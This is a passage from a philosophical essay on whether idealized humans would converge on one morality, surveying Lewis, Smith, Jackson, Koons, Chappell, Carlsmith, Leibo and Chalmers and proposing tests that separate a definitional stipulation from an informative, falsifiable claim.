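In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Valuing a thing, for him, meant desiring to desire it. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes desires to smoke but doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can.

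One of the five questions Lewis listed about the definition is who "we" are. If "we" means all humans, then honesty is a value only if every human would value it under ideal conditions. If people differ enough, nothing would be a value. If "we" means the speaker and people like him, there will be plenty of values, but Anna may use "value" to refer to what her group would value, while Bob uses it to refer to what his would. If the group is only the speaker, this becomes the per-person definition, on which "right" refers to the standard that the speaker's own idealization yields.

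So Lewis's theory changes little if "we" turns out to be a small group. Anna can still be mistaken about what is valuable, since she may never have properly imagined what she praises, and she can still disagree with other members of her group. But she can no longer disagree with outsiders, so Chappell's complaint about Bob and Sally applies between groups instead of individuals.

A relativist might try to keep Anna and Bob from talking past each other by making the truth of a value claim depend on who assesses it. Both would then be considering the same claim, that honesty is a value, and it would be true for Anna and false for Bob. But neither would be mistaken, so this won't satisfy someone who thinks that moral disagreement requires a mistake on one side.

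Lewis thought the meaning of "value" leaves open how much agreement it requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called his equation equivocally analytic, meaning that it is true by definition on some ways of making our ordinary concept precise but not on others. At the end of the paper, he conceded that strictly speaking, nothing perfectly deserves the name "value", though the things we are disposed to value deserve it well enough if we speak loosely. On this view, failed agreement is much less serious. Someone who insists that a real value must appeal to everyone will conclude that there are none, while someone who uses the word more loosely will go on talking about values and mean ours. Both could accept every fact about what people would value and disagree only about how strictly to use the word.

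### Smith and the citizens of Leningrad

Michael Smith, who wrote for the same symposium as Lewis, thought that moral talk commits us to much more. Strandberg (2024) explains in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* that Smith was trying to reconcile three plausible claims: that moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts, that they motivate people to act, and that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. His solution depends on what fully rational people would want.

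Smith (1989) began by contrasting morality with taste. If one person prefers Turner's paintings and another prefers Pollock's, they can put it down to taste and leave it there. But when people disagree about how much justice matters compared with self-interest, they ask each other for reasons. Smith inferred that they are looking for reasons that would convince any rational creature.

The philosopher Philippa Foot asked why morality has to be something reason requires of everyone. The citizens of Leningrad defended their city during the siege because they loved it, and it didn't trouble them that reason doesn't require everyone to love Leningrad. Foot suggested that we could think of moral people in the same way, as volunteers who happen to love justice and truth.

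Smith replied that the comparison supports him. A Leningrader can happily admit that he would have loved Berlin if he had grown up there, and it would be absurd for him to disapprove of a Berliner who doesn't want to live in Leningrad. Suppose that I care about justice and you care only about yourself. We argue, neither persuades the other, and we begin to suspect that we differ only because of how we were brought up. If so, you have made no mistake. I may still dislike you, but my dislike would be like Smith's dislike of people who grin constantly, which he said he would readily get rid of given a method and a motive. He thought that we rightly panic at the idea that our objection to selfishness is no better founded.

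Smith therefore proposed that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. His example was a principle of limited altruism. If you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is desirable, at least until we find a reason against it. Smith compared this with the principle that if an end is desirable, so are the means to it. A woman is irrational if she thinks it desirable to catch the 8.15 and knows that she must leave now, but sees nothing desirable about leaving. If the principle of limited altruism is valid, a person is irrational in the same sense if he sees a child in pain and knows he can help, but sees nothing desirable about helping.

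Smith acknowledged how much depends on that "if". He wrote that his theory reconciles the three claims only at the level of concepts. The panic over Leningrad may show that we think of morality as something reason requires, but it can't show that we're right. If no principle like limited altruism is valid, then every judgment that some act is right is, strictly speaking, false. We could then accept an error theory like J. L. Mackie's, which holds that all ordinary moral judgments are mistaken. Smith pointed out that we could instead decide that rightness isn't everything we thought it was, and suggested that he might then prefer a relativistic account of it.

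In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith stated the commitment in terms of convergence. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes two claims from the book. The first is that claims about normative reasons, meaning considerations that justify an action, can be true only if the hypothetical desires of fully rational creatures converge. The second is that we have grounds for some confidence that they will. Someone can accept the first claim and still deny that the desires will converge, but must then conclude that nobody has a normative reason to do anything, including to pull a drowning child out of a pond.

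Smith's theory comes closest to the single-standard definition, on which morality is the one standard that every idealized human reaches. He argued that this standard exists separately from the definition, partly from the fact that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation of this tendency is that people's desires would converge if they were fully rational.

Smith's requirement is also stronger than the unity claim, because it covers all rational creatures. If every idealized human would reach the same standard but some equally rational species on another planet would not, humans would share one morality on the per-person definition, but by Smith's requirement they would have no normative reasons. The failure of his theory would therefore not show that humans differ. If all fully rational creatures did converge, so would idealized humans, provided that idealization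 makes them fully rational.

Sobel argued that Smith had not adequately justified either claim. The historical evidence only weakly supports a claim about every rational creature. People who come to agree after an argument usually share a language, a society and a species, any of which might explain their agreement. Some disputes end because one side dies out or loses power. An observer would need to separate these cases from those in which reasons changed people's minds before using past agreement as evidence of where reasoning leads.

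Hubin, who was pessimistic too, argued in *Converging on values* (1999) that anyone who shares this pessimism but still thinks that normative reasons exist must give up either Smith's account of what such reasons are or his view that they are the same for everyone. Hubin also thought that building substantive requirements into the word "rational" was too easy a way to secure convergence. If we stipulate that a rational person cares about others' pain, then rational people will agree that pain matters, but we will have learned nothing about people who reason well and don't care.

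Smith's defenders have a better argument, which compares desires with beliefs about logic and mathematics. Suppose a statement is true a priori if everyone would accept it after making their initial beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. Someone with perfectly coherent beliefs might still reject mathematics, but few people worry that this possibility leaves us with no mathematical truths. Smith's defenders ask why we should worry more about desires. The usual reply is that the desires a person has after reflection depend heavily on those he had before it. A selfish man, for example, can make his desires more coherent by dropping his occasional fits of generosity. The comparison shows that the mere possibility of a coherent dissenter is not enough to refute a theory of this kind, because we can imagine such a dissenter about arithmetic too. But it gives no evidence that the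 selfish man would become less selfish.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) withdraws part of his earlier position. He still asks whether we can criticize intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, by reasoning. But he now thinks *The Moral Problem* gave the wrong answer, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. If being an agent at all brings certain desires with it, agents might converge on those desires whatever else they want.

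### Jackson's mature morality

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson relied on discussion instead of a list of ideal traits. He started from folk morality, the network of opinions through which ordinary people understand words such as "right", "fair" and "cruel". People constantly criticize and revise these opinions, and Jackson used the term "mature folk morality" for the theory they would hold at the end of this process. He held that moral words name whatever properties fill the roles that this mature theory gives them. "Right" gets its meaning from its place in the network, much as "bishop" gets its meaning from the rules of chess.

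Jackson thought that folk morality already includes an expectation of agreement, because people would hardly bother to argue about moral questions if they didn't think enough critical reflection could resolve them. He hoped and believed that they were right, but he treated this as a matter of fact that could turn out otherwise. If it did, he said, different groups would have different mature moralities, and their members would mean different things by moral words to the extent that those moralities differed. Readers should then take his claims about what is right as relative to a group.

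Jackson's theory starts close to the single-standard definition, but if agreement fails, it falls back on a version of the per-person definition that applies to groups. Agreement is therefore a prediction about what critical discussion would produce, and "right" still has a meaning if that prediction is wrong. Smith's 1994 position has no such fallback. If the same ten people were still split six to four over eating meat after perfect discussion, Jackson would say there were two moralities, while Smith would have to say there was no normative reason on either side.

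Jackson's fallback has its own problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for welfare, and a Kantian, who judges them by duty, both seem to understand the word "wrong" while disagreeing about what is wrong. If they would still disagree after critical discussion, the fallback implies that they have been using the word in two senses, and so have not been disagreeing about the same thing.

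### The myth of the innocent disposition

Lewis worried about a different failure, in which we all agree but might have agreed on something else. Had human psychology been different, we might have valued seasickness and petty sleaze above everything, and it seems wrong to say that they would then have been values. Lewis could make "value" rigid, so that it refers to what we are actually disposed to value even when we describe such a world. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, notes that this did not satisfy Lewis, who wrote that the trick seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry than to make it go away". We can no longer truly say that seasickness would have been a value in that world, but its inhabitants can use the same trick to dismiss what we care about.

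Koons raised this objection against all theories on which an emotion, desire or similar response settles what is morally true, starting with emotions. After Chinese soldiers had killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, a surviving monk expressed sadness at the stain on the soldiers' own souls. Another person might feel anger or disgust, and Koons thought all of these responses can be appropriate. Anger can also be an appropriate response to incompetence, which isn't immoral. He concluded that no single emotion distinguishes wrong acts from others. A defender could reply, as Jesse Prinz does according to the encyclopedia, that blame consists of different emotions in different circumstances. On his account, people feel disgust when someone else violates what they see as the natural order, and shame when they violate it themselves.

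That reply does not answer Koons's more general argument. Defenders of these theories usually say that our responses vary now but would converge under ideal conditions. Koons answered that this assumes everyone has the same generic disposition, which would deliver the same verdict once we supplied the facts, and called this assumption "the myth of the innocent disposition". Actual dispositions have a history, so what people would feel under ideal conditions depends partly on the moral beliefs they brought with them. A person committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating meat with full knowledge and a perfect imagination, while somebody without that commitment might not object to killing an animal painlessly for food.

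He also argued that the theorist cannot repair it by choosing better starting points. If we require the judges to begin with the correct moral commitments, we are using morality to define morality. If we strip away all their commitments, we remove their prejudices about animal rights but also their views about promises, and what remains will be too crude to settle much.

Koons's example gives a reason to doubt that ideal people will agree, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who claims to know they will. But it doesn't show that they won't. Koons wrote that the committed person would "probably" go on condemning meat, but a page later he took it as given that our dispositions will diverge. Scientists also approach an experiment with different theories, and good evidence often brings them together. Idealization as Yudkowsky describes it includes hearing every argument and learning what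 really moves you, so the two people would also know how their upbringing had shaped their feelings about animals. That knowledge might loosen their commitments, or each of them might look at where theirs came from and approve.

He did not conclude that morality is relative. He thought that people need some benevolence to start and sustain a moral practice, but that their responses do not make moral claims true. Emotions may alert us to suffering, and we can then work out rules that protect people's welfare or autonomy. This view fits none of the four definitions, which all make morality depend on what idealized people would judge. But part of his argument presumes that morality is objective, so that part will not persuade a relativist who disagrees.

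### Reasonable people and stubborn Bob

Chappell's view avoids Koons's argument in a similar way, because under it a person's actual psychology does not determine what counts as ideal. Yudkowsky imagined Bob and Sally each expecting to persuade the other. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Chappell replied that they expect this because the concept of morality essentially involves standards that all fully reasonable agents share.

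Chappell then asked what Yudkowsky would say about a Bob who cannot be persuaded. This Bob insists that abortion is wrong, although this conflicts with other things he says, and nothing short of brain surgery would correct his reasoning. Chappell wanted to be able to say that Bob is simply mistaken. But if Bob's standard is what he would believe after hearing various facts and arguments, it will include his error, because hearing them wouldn't change his mind.

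This is a good objection to some idealizing procedures, and it explains why Chappell wanted a standard of reasonableness that doesn't come from Bob. But it leads back to Carl's complaint about the pencil maximizer. Carl called Chappell's account of reasonableness "somewhat gerrymandered", meaning shaped to produce the desired result.

Chappell insisted that "reasonable" is a primitive notion, since he thought explanation has to stop somewhere and may as well stop there. He also replied that Carl was relying on similar notions himself. Calling the machine "superintelligent" or crediting it with "superhuman understanding" already involves judging how well it thinks, and Chappell doubted that a pencil maximizer could deserve either description. It might update its beliefs by the rules of probability and choose excellent means to its ends, yet still reject induction.

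A machine that rejects induction may be consistent, so some norms of thought go beyond consistency, but this doesn't show that moral norms are among them. A pencil maximizer could have sensible expectations about the future, since it would need them to run its factories. Chappell has to add that such a machine would still be missing something as a thinker, which he offered as a hypothesis. His theory comes closest to the single-standard definition, with reasonable agents in place of idealized humans. It would become the filtered definition if someone's moral dissent were the only evidence that he was unreasonable. If reasonableness is a primitive notion, nobody has to argue that way, but critics have no independent way to tell when someone does.

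### Whether anyone may assume convergence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked what the difference between these theories would mean for people with the power to shape the future. His essay *On the abolition of man* (2024) discusses a book by the novelist and critic C. S. Lewis, who believed in an objective moral law that all cultures have recognized. The book imagines a generation of "conditioners" who learn to determine the values of everyone born after them. Lewis gives the example of a Roman father who sincerely teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country, and so passes on what he takes to be a truth that binds them both. A father who teaches this only because he finds the belief useful is treating the boy as a poultry-keeper treats young birds.

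Carlsmith thinks that advanced artificial intelligence might put people living today in the position of C. S. Lewis's conditioners. Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI act on what humans would want if they were idealized. Even if everyone now alive took part, they would be few compared with the future people their choice affects. Convergence among present humans would settle what the AI should do, but it would not by itself answer Lewis. If there is an objective morality that every clear-sighted mind would recognize, it binds present and future people alike. If our agreement merely reflects the nature we happen to share, someone with a different nature has no reason to see it as more than our preference. Conditioners could also manufacture agreement by giving all later generations the same values. A survey of those generations would then find complete agreement,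 but this would not be evidence of where free reflection leads.

He had already questioned the idealization of a single person's values in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). A person can become better informed and more reflective in many ways. These may lead to different values, and there may be no fact about which of them reveals what the person really values. At some point, the person would have to choose which process to trust. Under the per-person definition, "Bob's standard" may therefore not refer to a single standard, so we can't ask whether it matches Sally's until somebody has picked a process.

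Yudkowsky had warned that an AI that intensely pursues slightly wrong values would destroy almost everything worth having. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asked why this should not also apply to humans. If Anna's idealized standard differs slightly from Bob's, a future built precisely to Anna's might look almost worthless to Bob. Bob and Sally were content to treat their standards as one if they matched to the third decimal place, which may be close enough for an argument about abortion but isn't obviously close enough for deciding the whole future. Yudkowsky may have exaggerated how fragile value is, and people who care about compromise could build a future with room for both standards. But a defender of human unity who insists that tiny differences are catastrophic in machines needs to explain why they wouldn't be in humans.

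Joel Leibo and colleagues argue in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025) that much work on aligning AI with human values depends on an unstated "axiom of rational convergence", which holds that rational agents under ideal conditions would eventually reach a single ethics through discussion. They consider this axiom doubtful and unnecessary. In their view, designers should treat lasting disagreement as normal and aim to manage conflict. They want AI systems to follow the norms of the setting they work in, let communities adapt them, keep adjusting as norms change, and answer to many centres of authority instead of one.

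Leibo and colleagues criticize defining morality as a single standard while taking for granted that such a standard exists. Smith and Jackson did not take this for granted, and Yudkowsky wrote that the hoped-for overlap between people's values might not exist. The criticism does apply to an engineer who builds one set of values into a product for the whole world and assumes that reasonable users will come to accept them. But it doesn't show that idealized people would disagree, because the lasting moral diversity that worries Leibo and colleagues is among actual people, who lack information and have not heard each other's best arguments.

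The proposal doesn't need to show that to work as advice for acting under uncertainty. A system built for a single ethics would impose some people's values on the rest if people would never converge. Even if they would converge, a system built for disagreement might help them live together in the meantime, though it could also entrench mistakes. For example, a community that regards revenge killing as a duty would get an AI adapted to its norms, even if every member would abandon the practice after hearing what Sally has heard.

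## Tests that separate a stipulation from an informative criterion

Someone who says "All humans share one morality" may be reporting something about people, or may only be showing how he uses the word "morality". To find out which, we can ask whether he has an informative criterion, meaning a test for sameness of morality that we can apply without already knowing the answer and that can come out either way. A doctor who diagnoses malaria by looking for parasites in a patient's blood has an informative criterion, but one who calls every fever malaria does not, because no feverish patient could show that she is wrong.

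There are three ways to check whether the claim is informative or only true by definition. We can restate it without its moral words, specify what makes a person idealized without mentioning the verdicts we hope to get, and name in advance a result that would refute it.

### Saying it without the moral words

The philosopher David Chalmers starts *Verbal Disputes* with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. James asks whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. Everyone knows how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing left to argue about once somebody points out the two meanings.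 Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means.

Chalmers recommends finding verbal disputes by elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a remaining disagreement that would settle the original question if it were resolved. If two people argue about whether a defendant is a murderer, they will still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim when they stop using the word "murderer". If they argue about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that without the word "planet" they agree about Pluto's size, its orbit and everything else about it. They may still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but Chalmers doesn't count that as part of the dispute, because it affects the answer about Pluto only by affecting what "planet" means.

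Yudkowsky had given similar advice in early 2008, before his essays on morality. He named it after the party game Taboo, in which players describe a thing without using the obvious words for it. In his example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When neither may say "sound", Albert says the tree makes the air vibrate, Barry says nobody hears it, and they find they agree. Yudkowsky added that people should describe what they would observe and the mechanism behind it, rather than just replace the old label with a new one.

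Chalmers notes that elimination can also clarify what a single person is claiming, so we can try it on the claim that humans share one morality. We have to give up "moral", "right", "wrong", "should", "ought" and their relatives. What remains is something like this:

Any two people would want everyone to follow the same rules if each of them knew all the facts, had heard every argument that would move them, and understood their own motives.

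This is a prediction, because the meaning of the words doesn't guarantee it. It implies, for instance, that if Anna and Victor had full information, either both would want a rule against killing a murderer's brother in revenge or neither would.

The phrase "want everyone to follow" is meant to set aside preferences that don't bear on the claim. If Bob still supports Arsenal after all this and Sally still supports Liverpool, nobody will think the claim has failed. We can't exclude such preferences by calling them non-moral, because we have given up the word "moral". Rules that people want everyone to follow are a rough substitute, close to Yudkowsky's distinction between the values we would enforce and a taste for pepperoni. The substitute needs more work, because it also covers the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

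That restatement uses the per-person definition. The overlap definition counts only the verdicts that all idealized humans share, and it does much worse. Restated without moral words, the claim becomes "Everyone would accept the rules that everyone would accept", which predicts nothing about Anna or Victor.

Chalmers calls one variant of the method, for disputes about what some X is, the subscript gambit. We drop the word and introduce two new ones, X₁ and X₂, for the two proposed definitions. For example, people who argue about free will can talk about freedom₁, the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂, the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Then we see whether these people still disagree about either.

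Suppose a defender of human moral unity uses the overlap definition of morality (morality₁) and a critic uses the per-person definition (morality₂). Their dispute was verbal if they both accept that all humans trivially share morality₁ and that humans don't all share morality₂, since Victor would still approve of revenge whatever he learned. But if the defender expects Victor to change his mind and the critic doesn't, they really disagree about Victor.

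So we can't give the sentence "All humans share one morality" a single classification that holds for everyone who uses it. Chalmers says that any sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another. He also mentions verbal agreement, where two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. For example, two defenders of moral unity might expect opposite things of Victor without noticing that they disagree.

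Some people will reply that they still disagree about whether morality₁ or morality₂ is *really* morality. Chalmers discusses a similar reply about physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He thinks that once the parties agree on everything else about the two candidates, they can only be asking how a community uses the word or should use it. He calls caring about more than that "fetishistic". But he doesn't apply this to every word, and moral words may be among the exceptions.

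### Where the vocabulary runs out

Suppose a Kantian, who judges acts by duty, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results, disagree about whether a certain lie is right. They agree about who told it, why, and what happened afterwards. If they can't use the word "right", they will say they disagree about whether people ought to tell such lies. If they can't use "ought" or any other moral word either, they can no longer state any disagreement.

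By the usual standard, their dispute would be verbal, but Chalmers thinks that conclusion would be hasty, because they may just lack other words to express it. If a language's only adjective were "tall", people who couldn't use that word would be unable to say what they disagreed about, but their disagreement about somebody's height would be real. Chalmers calls a concept bedrock if people can have substantive disputes about it that no one can restate in more basic terms. His candidates include "ought" and "conscious". Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour, for example, and still disagree about whether the mouse has experiences.

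Few concepts are bedrock. If two people agree about an object's wheels, engine and use but not about whether it is a car, hardly anyone would say that "car" is a bedrock concept. But Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof method for telling which concepts are bedrock. Some subjectivists about morality think that no moral concept is, and that two people who agree on all the non-moral facts but still disagree morally are only expressing different preferences.

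This affects the argument between Yudkowsky and Chappell over whether Bob and Sally really disagree if their standards differ. Chalmers thinks people can share a bedrock concept while making very different judgments with it. If "wrong" expresses such a concept, Bob and Sally do disagree, as Chappell said. This answer fits less well with Yudkowsky's own advice to replace every label with a description, because "ought" is a label.

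We can state the prediction about Anna and Victor without "ought", even if nothing else can replace the word, because the prediction concerns which rules people would want under certain conditions. We can't do the same for the view that one set of duties binds all humans whether or not anyone would ever recognize them. That view may be true, but it doesn't imply that idealized humans would agree, so a survey of idealized humans wouldn't test it.

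Elimination can also fail because people take away the wrong word. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, describes a conversation about American elections. Aidan says that Sanders won the election with 79.6 per cent of the vote, and Evan insists that it was 69.8 per cent. Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan means the Hawaiian one, and both figures are correct. Banning "won" or "vote" wouldn't reveal the problem, which is that they have different elections in mind. Miller complains that Chalmers makes verbal disputes depend on context without saying how to find the right context.

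People who argue about human moral unity can wrongly assume that they mean the same thing by "humans" and "agree". One may mean everyone alive today, while the other includes ancient Romans. One may count two people as agreeing if they accept the same general principles, while the other requires the same verdict on every case. Miller suggests looking at the common ground, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's term for what all the speakers accept for the purposes of the conversation and know that the others accept. Before arguing about whether humans agree, a defender and a critic could write down which humans they mean and on which questions.

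### Whatever it takes

Our restatement contains no moral words, but phrases like "knew all the facts" and "every argument that would move them" may still assume moral judgments. If we count a person as knowing all the facts only when he agrees with us, the prediction is again true by definition.

Philosophers met this problem when they asked which properties depend on our judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains the approach of the British philosopher Crispin Wright, which begins with what he called the Basic Equation. For any object x and any suitable subject S,

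x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under conditions C.

If F is "red", C might require that the object is in full view, outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day, and that S has normal eyesight and is paying attention. We can check each of these without knowing what colour the object is.

The equation is trivially true if we define the judges and the conditions as whatever it takes to get the answer right, as with Vallentyne's perfect squareness detectors. We can do this for any property, so it can't show which ones depend on our judgment. Wright therefore ruled out such conditions, as did Mark Johnston, who coined the term "response-dependence" for properties tied to our responses. In 2002, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit likewise required independent grounds for calling the conditions favourable.

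Wright's ban on whatever-it-takes conditions is one of four requirements that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Another is that anyone who understands the word "red" can know the equation without doing research. A third is that C must not take for granted any facts about which things are F. Shape has trouble meeting this requirement, because an observer judges an object's shape by looking at it from several sides, and must assume that the shape stays the same meanwhile. The fourth is that there must be no better explanation of why the judgments match the facts. People are nearly infallible about whether they are in pain, but this is because they feel the pain, not because judging that they are in pain causes it.

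Colour meets all four requirements. To see whether morality does, Wright considered the judgment that a man called Jones had made a culpably insensitive remark. A good judge would examine Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and pay close attention. But she would also have to be what Wright called a morally suitable subject, with the right principles or sentiments. To decide who is suitable, we already have to know something about which remarks are culpably insensitive. And if we require everything a judge needs to get the answer right, we are back to a "whatever it takes" condition. Wright concluded that moral qualities aren't like colours in this respect, and he didn't think they are like shapes either.

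Wright wanted conditions under which people's judgments would settle what is right. A defender of human moral unity only needs conditions under which to compare idealized humans and see whether they agree, and these don't have to guarantee that anybody is correct. He can therefore drop the requirement of moral suitability. But then he has to admit that idealized humans might agree on something terrible, and if he defines morality by their agreement, he will have to call it right.

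There is a further catch in the equation. Suppose it holds for every suitable subject, and that Anna and Victor are both suitable and both in conditions C. Then

Anna judges that x is F ↔ x is F ↔ Victor judges that x is F.

So Anna and Victor agree. If we adopted the equation as our definition of "wrong", we could prove, without asking anyone, that all suitable people in conditions C agree about what is wrong. A definition shouldn't let us prove that, for the same reason that the definition of "raimex" shouldn't let us prove anything about the moon. Defining "red" this way does little harm, because we have plenty of evidence that people with normal eyesight agree about colours in daylight, but defining "wrong" this way assumes the agreement that is in dispute. Even for words like "red", Jackson and Pettit accepted that observers in favourable conditions might not converge on any property,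 in which case the word might not refer to one.

The conditions needed to judge something can also change the thing being judged. Johnston raised this problem, and the encyclopedia illustrates it with a red chameleon on a green carpet in the dark. To judge its colour properly we have to turn on the light, but then it turns green. Wright's solution was to say only that *if* the conditions hold, the chameleon is green if and only if a suitable observer judges that it is. This no longer implies anything about the colour of chameleons in the dark.

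Bob may be like the chameleon. If he gives up meat after we show him films from slaughterhouses for a month, the films may have revealed the standard he had all along, or they may have given him a new one. Wright's solution won't help us decide, because it applies only to people who know all the facts, and no one ever has. To say something about Bob as he is now, a defender has to claim that the films would reveal a standard he already has. This is why Yudkowsky asked whether the person would approve of the change, judging by the question he started with.

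### Informed, persuaded and undamaged

One test is whether we can specify the usual conditions of idealization without moral terms. "Fully informed" looks like the easiest condition to specify this way, because we can require that people know every non-moral fact, as Firth did with his ideal observer. Nobody could meet this requirement, so in practice we have to choose which facts to teach, and that choice may already involve a moral opinion. Someone who thinks animals matter will want people to learn how pigs suffer, and someone who thinks tradition matters will want them to learn what the Christmas roast means to their grandmothers. We can avoid this problem by letting each side add whatever facts it likes to the list. We can then test people on the list with ordinary questions, such as how long pigs live on a farm, before we ask what they think of eating them. Anyone who passes counts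 as informed, whatever they think about eating pigs.

"Valid argument" has a precise meaning in logic, which mentions no moral terms. An argument is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. Here is one:

1. Causing animals pain for the sake of a tastier meal is wrong.
2. Farming pigs causes them pain for the sake of a tastier meal.
3. So farming pigs is wrong.

Anna accepts the premises and therefore the conclusion. Bob is sure that farming pigs isn't wrong, accepts the second premise, and so rejects the first. He can't consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion, but logic alone doesn't determine which of the three he should change his mind about. Requiring valid reasoning is therefore easy to specify but too weak to make Anna and Bob agree. A defender could require people to accept *good* arguments, but if a good argument is one that leads to the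 right view about pigs, he is again requiring whatever it takes to reach that view.

A similar weakness affects inquiry in general. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that the truth is what everyone who inquires rationally for long enough is fated to agree on. Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, objected that what it is reasonable to believe often depends on what one already believes. If so, we can expect agreement only among inquirers who start with "the same baggage". He doubted that this threatens much of what we normally regard as factual, because the threat is widespread only if nothing limits which background beliefs people may choose. Much of what Anna and Bob would need to find out is whether anything limits their moral starting points in this way.

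Yudkowsky's version avoids the word "good". It includes the arguments that would sway a person who heard them, and we can identify these by observing who is swayed. But people are also swayed by flattery, fatigue and a pleasant voice. We could exclude these influences without using moral terms by explaining to the person afterwards how the argument worked on them, and counting their change of mind only if it lasts. This test would keep a proof in geometry and usually exclude a con man's speech.

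"Undamaged" is the riskiest of the three terms because we can end up using moral opinions to define it. We can specify it without them, by scans, by tests of memory and attention, or by what is statistically normal, which is how Wright specified good eyesight. But whether a difference counts as damage isn't always a purely physical question. A surgeon can see that a bullet has destroyed part of a brain. If she can see only that some part is smaller than average, she needs a reason to call this damage, and that reason can't be "he doesn't feel guilty" if we then use the diagnosis to dismiss his moral opinions.

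Self-knowledge raises the same worry. Wright asked whether a person's judgment about what he intends can settle what he does intend. It can't if he is deceiving himself, so the conditions under which his judgment counts ought to exclude self-deception. But people deceive themselves in countless ways, and excluding them all amounts to requiring whatever it takes for the person to be right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright's answer was to presume that people aren't deceiving themselves unless we have evidence that they are, for example because they say one thing and do another.

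We can treat Victor in the same way. When he says, after hearing everything, that he still approves of revenge, we presume that he knows his own mind. We have reason to doubt him if we learn that he weeps whenever he hears of a revenge killing and has twice hidden people from their pursuers, but not merely because he approves of revenge. This presumption can be mistaken, and Wright accepted that with it we can only reasonably believe the equation, not be certain of it.

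Perhaps an informative criterion can include some moral terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers, such as David Wiggins, deliberately put normative terms on both sides of the equation. They want to show how moral notions are connected, rather than reduce moral properties to anything else. If someone says that an act is cruel just when a kind person would be appalled by it, they have told us something about how cruelty relates to kindness, even though "kind" is a moral word.

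Moral content in C is harmless for that purpose. It can also be harmless when we are looking for agreement, as long as it doesn't cover the question we are asking. Suppose we admit only people who think it wrong to break a promise for a small profit. In our earlier table, this excludes Victor, and the four who remain all condemn revenge. They agree about promises by definition, but their agreement about revenge is a discovery, because the admission rule didn't mention revenge and might have let in someone who approved of it.

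However, we have discovered a fact about people who keep promises. We can't claim it holds for all humans, because we excluded one of them. A defender who uses moral content to select judges should say how many people he excluded and on which questions the selection guaranteed agreement.

### Survival of the fittest

Even a claim with independently specified conditions can become empty if its defender keeps revising them after the results come in. Wright argues that aiming at the truth constrains what people assert only if they can be mistaken about whether they have met that constraint. A defender of human moral unity should therefore be able to describe, before anyone collects the evidence, how the claim could turn out to be mistaken.

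Biologists have had to answer a similar demand. Critics of evolutionary theory have often complained that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. If the fittest organisms are defined as those that survive and reproduce, the phrase means only that the survivors survive. In 1979, the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered that fitness is a propensity, like solubility. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. An organism's fitness is its propensity to survive and reproduce in a given environment, but whether it does so also depends on luck.

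They used the example of identical twins standing together in a forest. Lightning kills one, and the other goes on to have children. If fitness is actual success, the survivor was much fitter, although the two were alike in every way that matters. If it is a propensity, they were equally fit. Mills and Beatty measured this propensity by the number of offspring we should expect. An animal with an even chance of leaving either none or four has an expected number of

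0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2,

whichever of the two happens.

It is still not very informative to say that organisms with a greater propensity to leave offspring will probably leave more. The informative claims concern what gives an organism this propensity. Someone who knows that birds hunt moths by sight can predict, before counting any survivors, that dark moths will do better than pale ones on sooty trees. If the pale moths do better, that person was wrong about which color helps moths on those trees.

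The claim that humans have a propensity to agree when idealized is in the same position. It means little if our only evidence for the propensity is that people agreed, and if whenever they disagree we say that something blocked it. We need a feature like the colour of the moths, which we can observe beforehand and use to predict who will agree and about what. A defender might say, for instance, that people who feel distress at a stranger's pain will come to oppose revenge once they have correct beliefs about what it does to a village. We can measure the distress and test the beliefs without asking whether anyone approves of revenge. If people with both still approve of it, the defender was wrong.

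We can also observe the propensity at work by idealizing people a little. Suppose two groups start 40 points apart on a 100-point scale of approval of revenge, and we give them three rounds of facts and arguments. If the gap shrinks to 20, then 10, then 5, it seems to be heading toward zero. If it shrinks to 30, then 26, then 25, it seems to be settling a little under 25. Neither series proves what would happen after a million rounds, but the first is evidence of convergence and the second of lasting disagreement, and a defender can say in advance which he expects.

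Unlike a claim about everyone, a claim about what people tend to do can be true even if many pairs of people would never agree. Evidence can still count against it. Suppose a defender predicts that at least 90 per cent of well-informed pairs will agree about revenge, and 15 of the 50 pairs in a study don't. If he is right and the pairs are independent, the probability of 15 or more disagreements is at most about 1 in 13,500, so he can't put the result down to bad luck as he could with a single disagreement.

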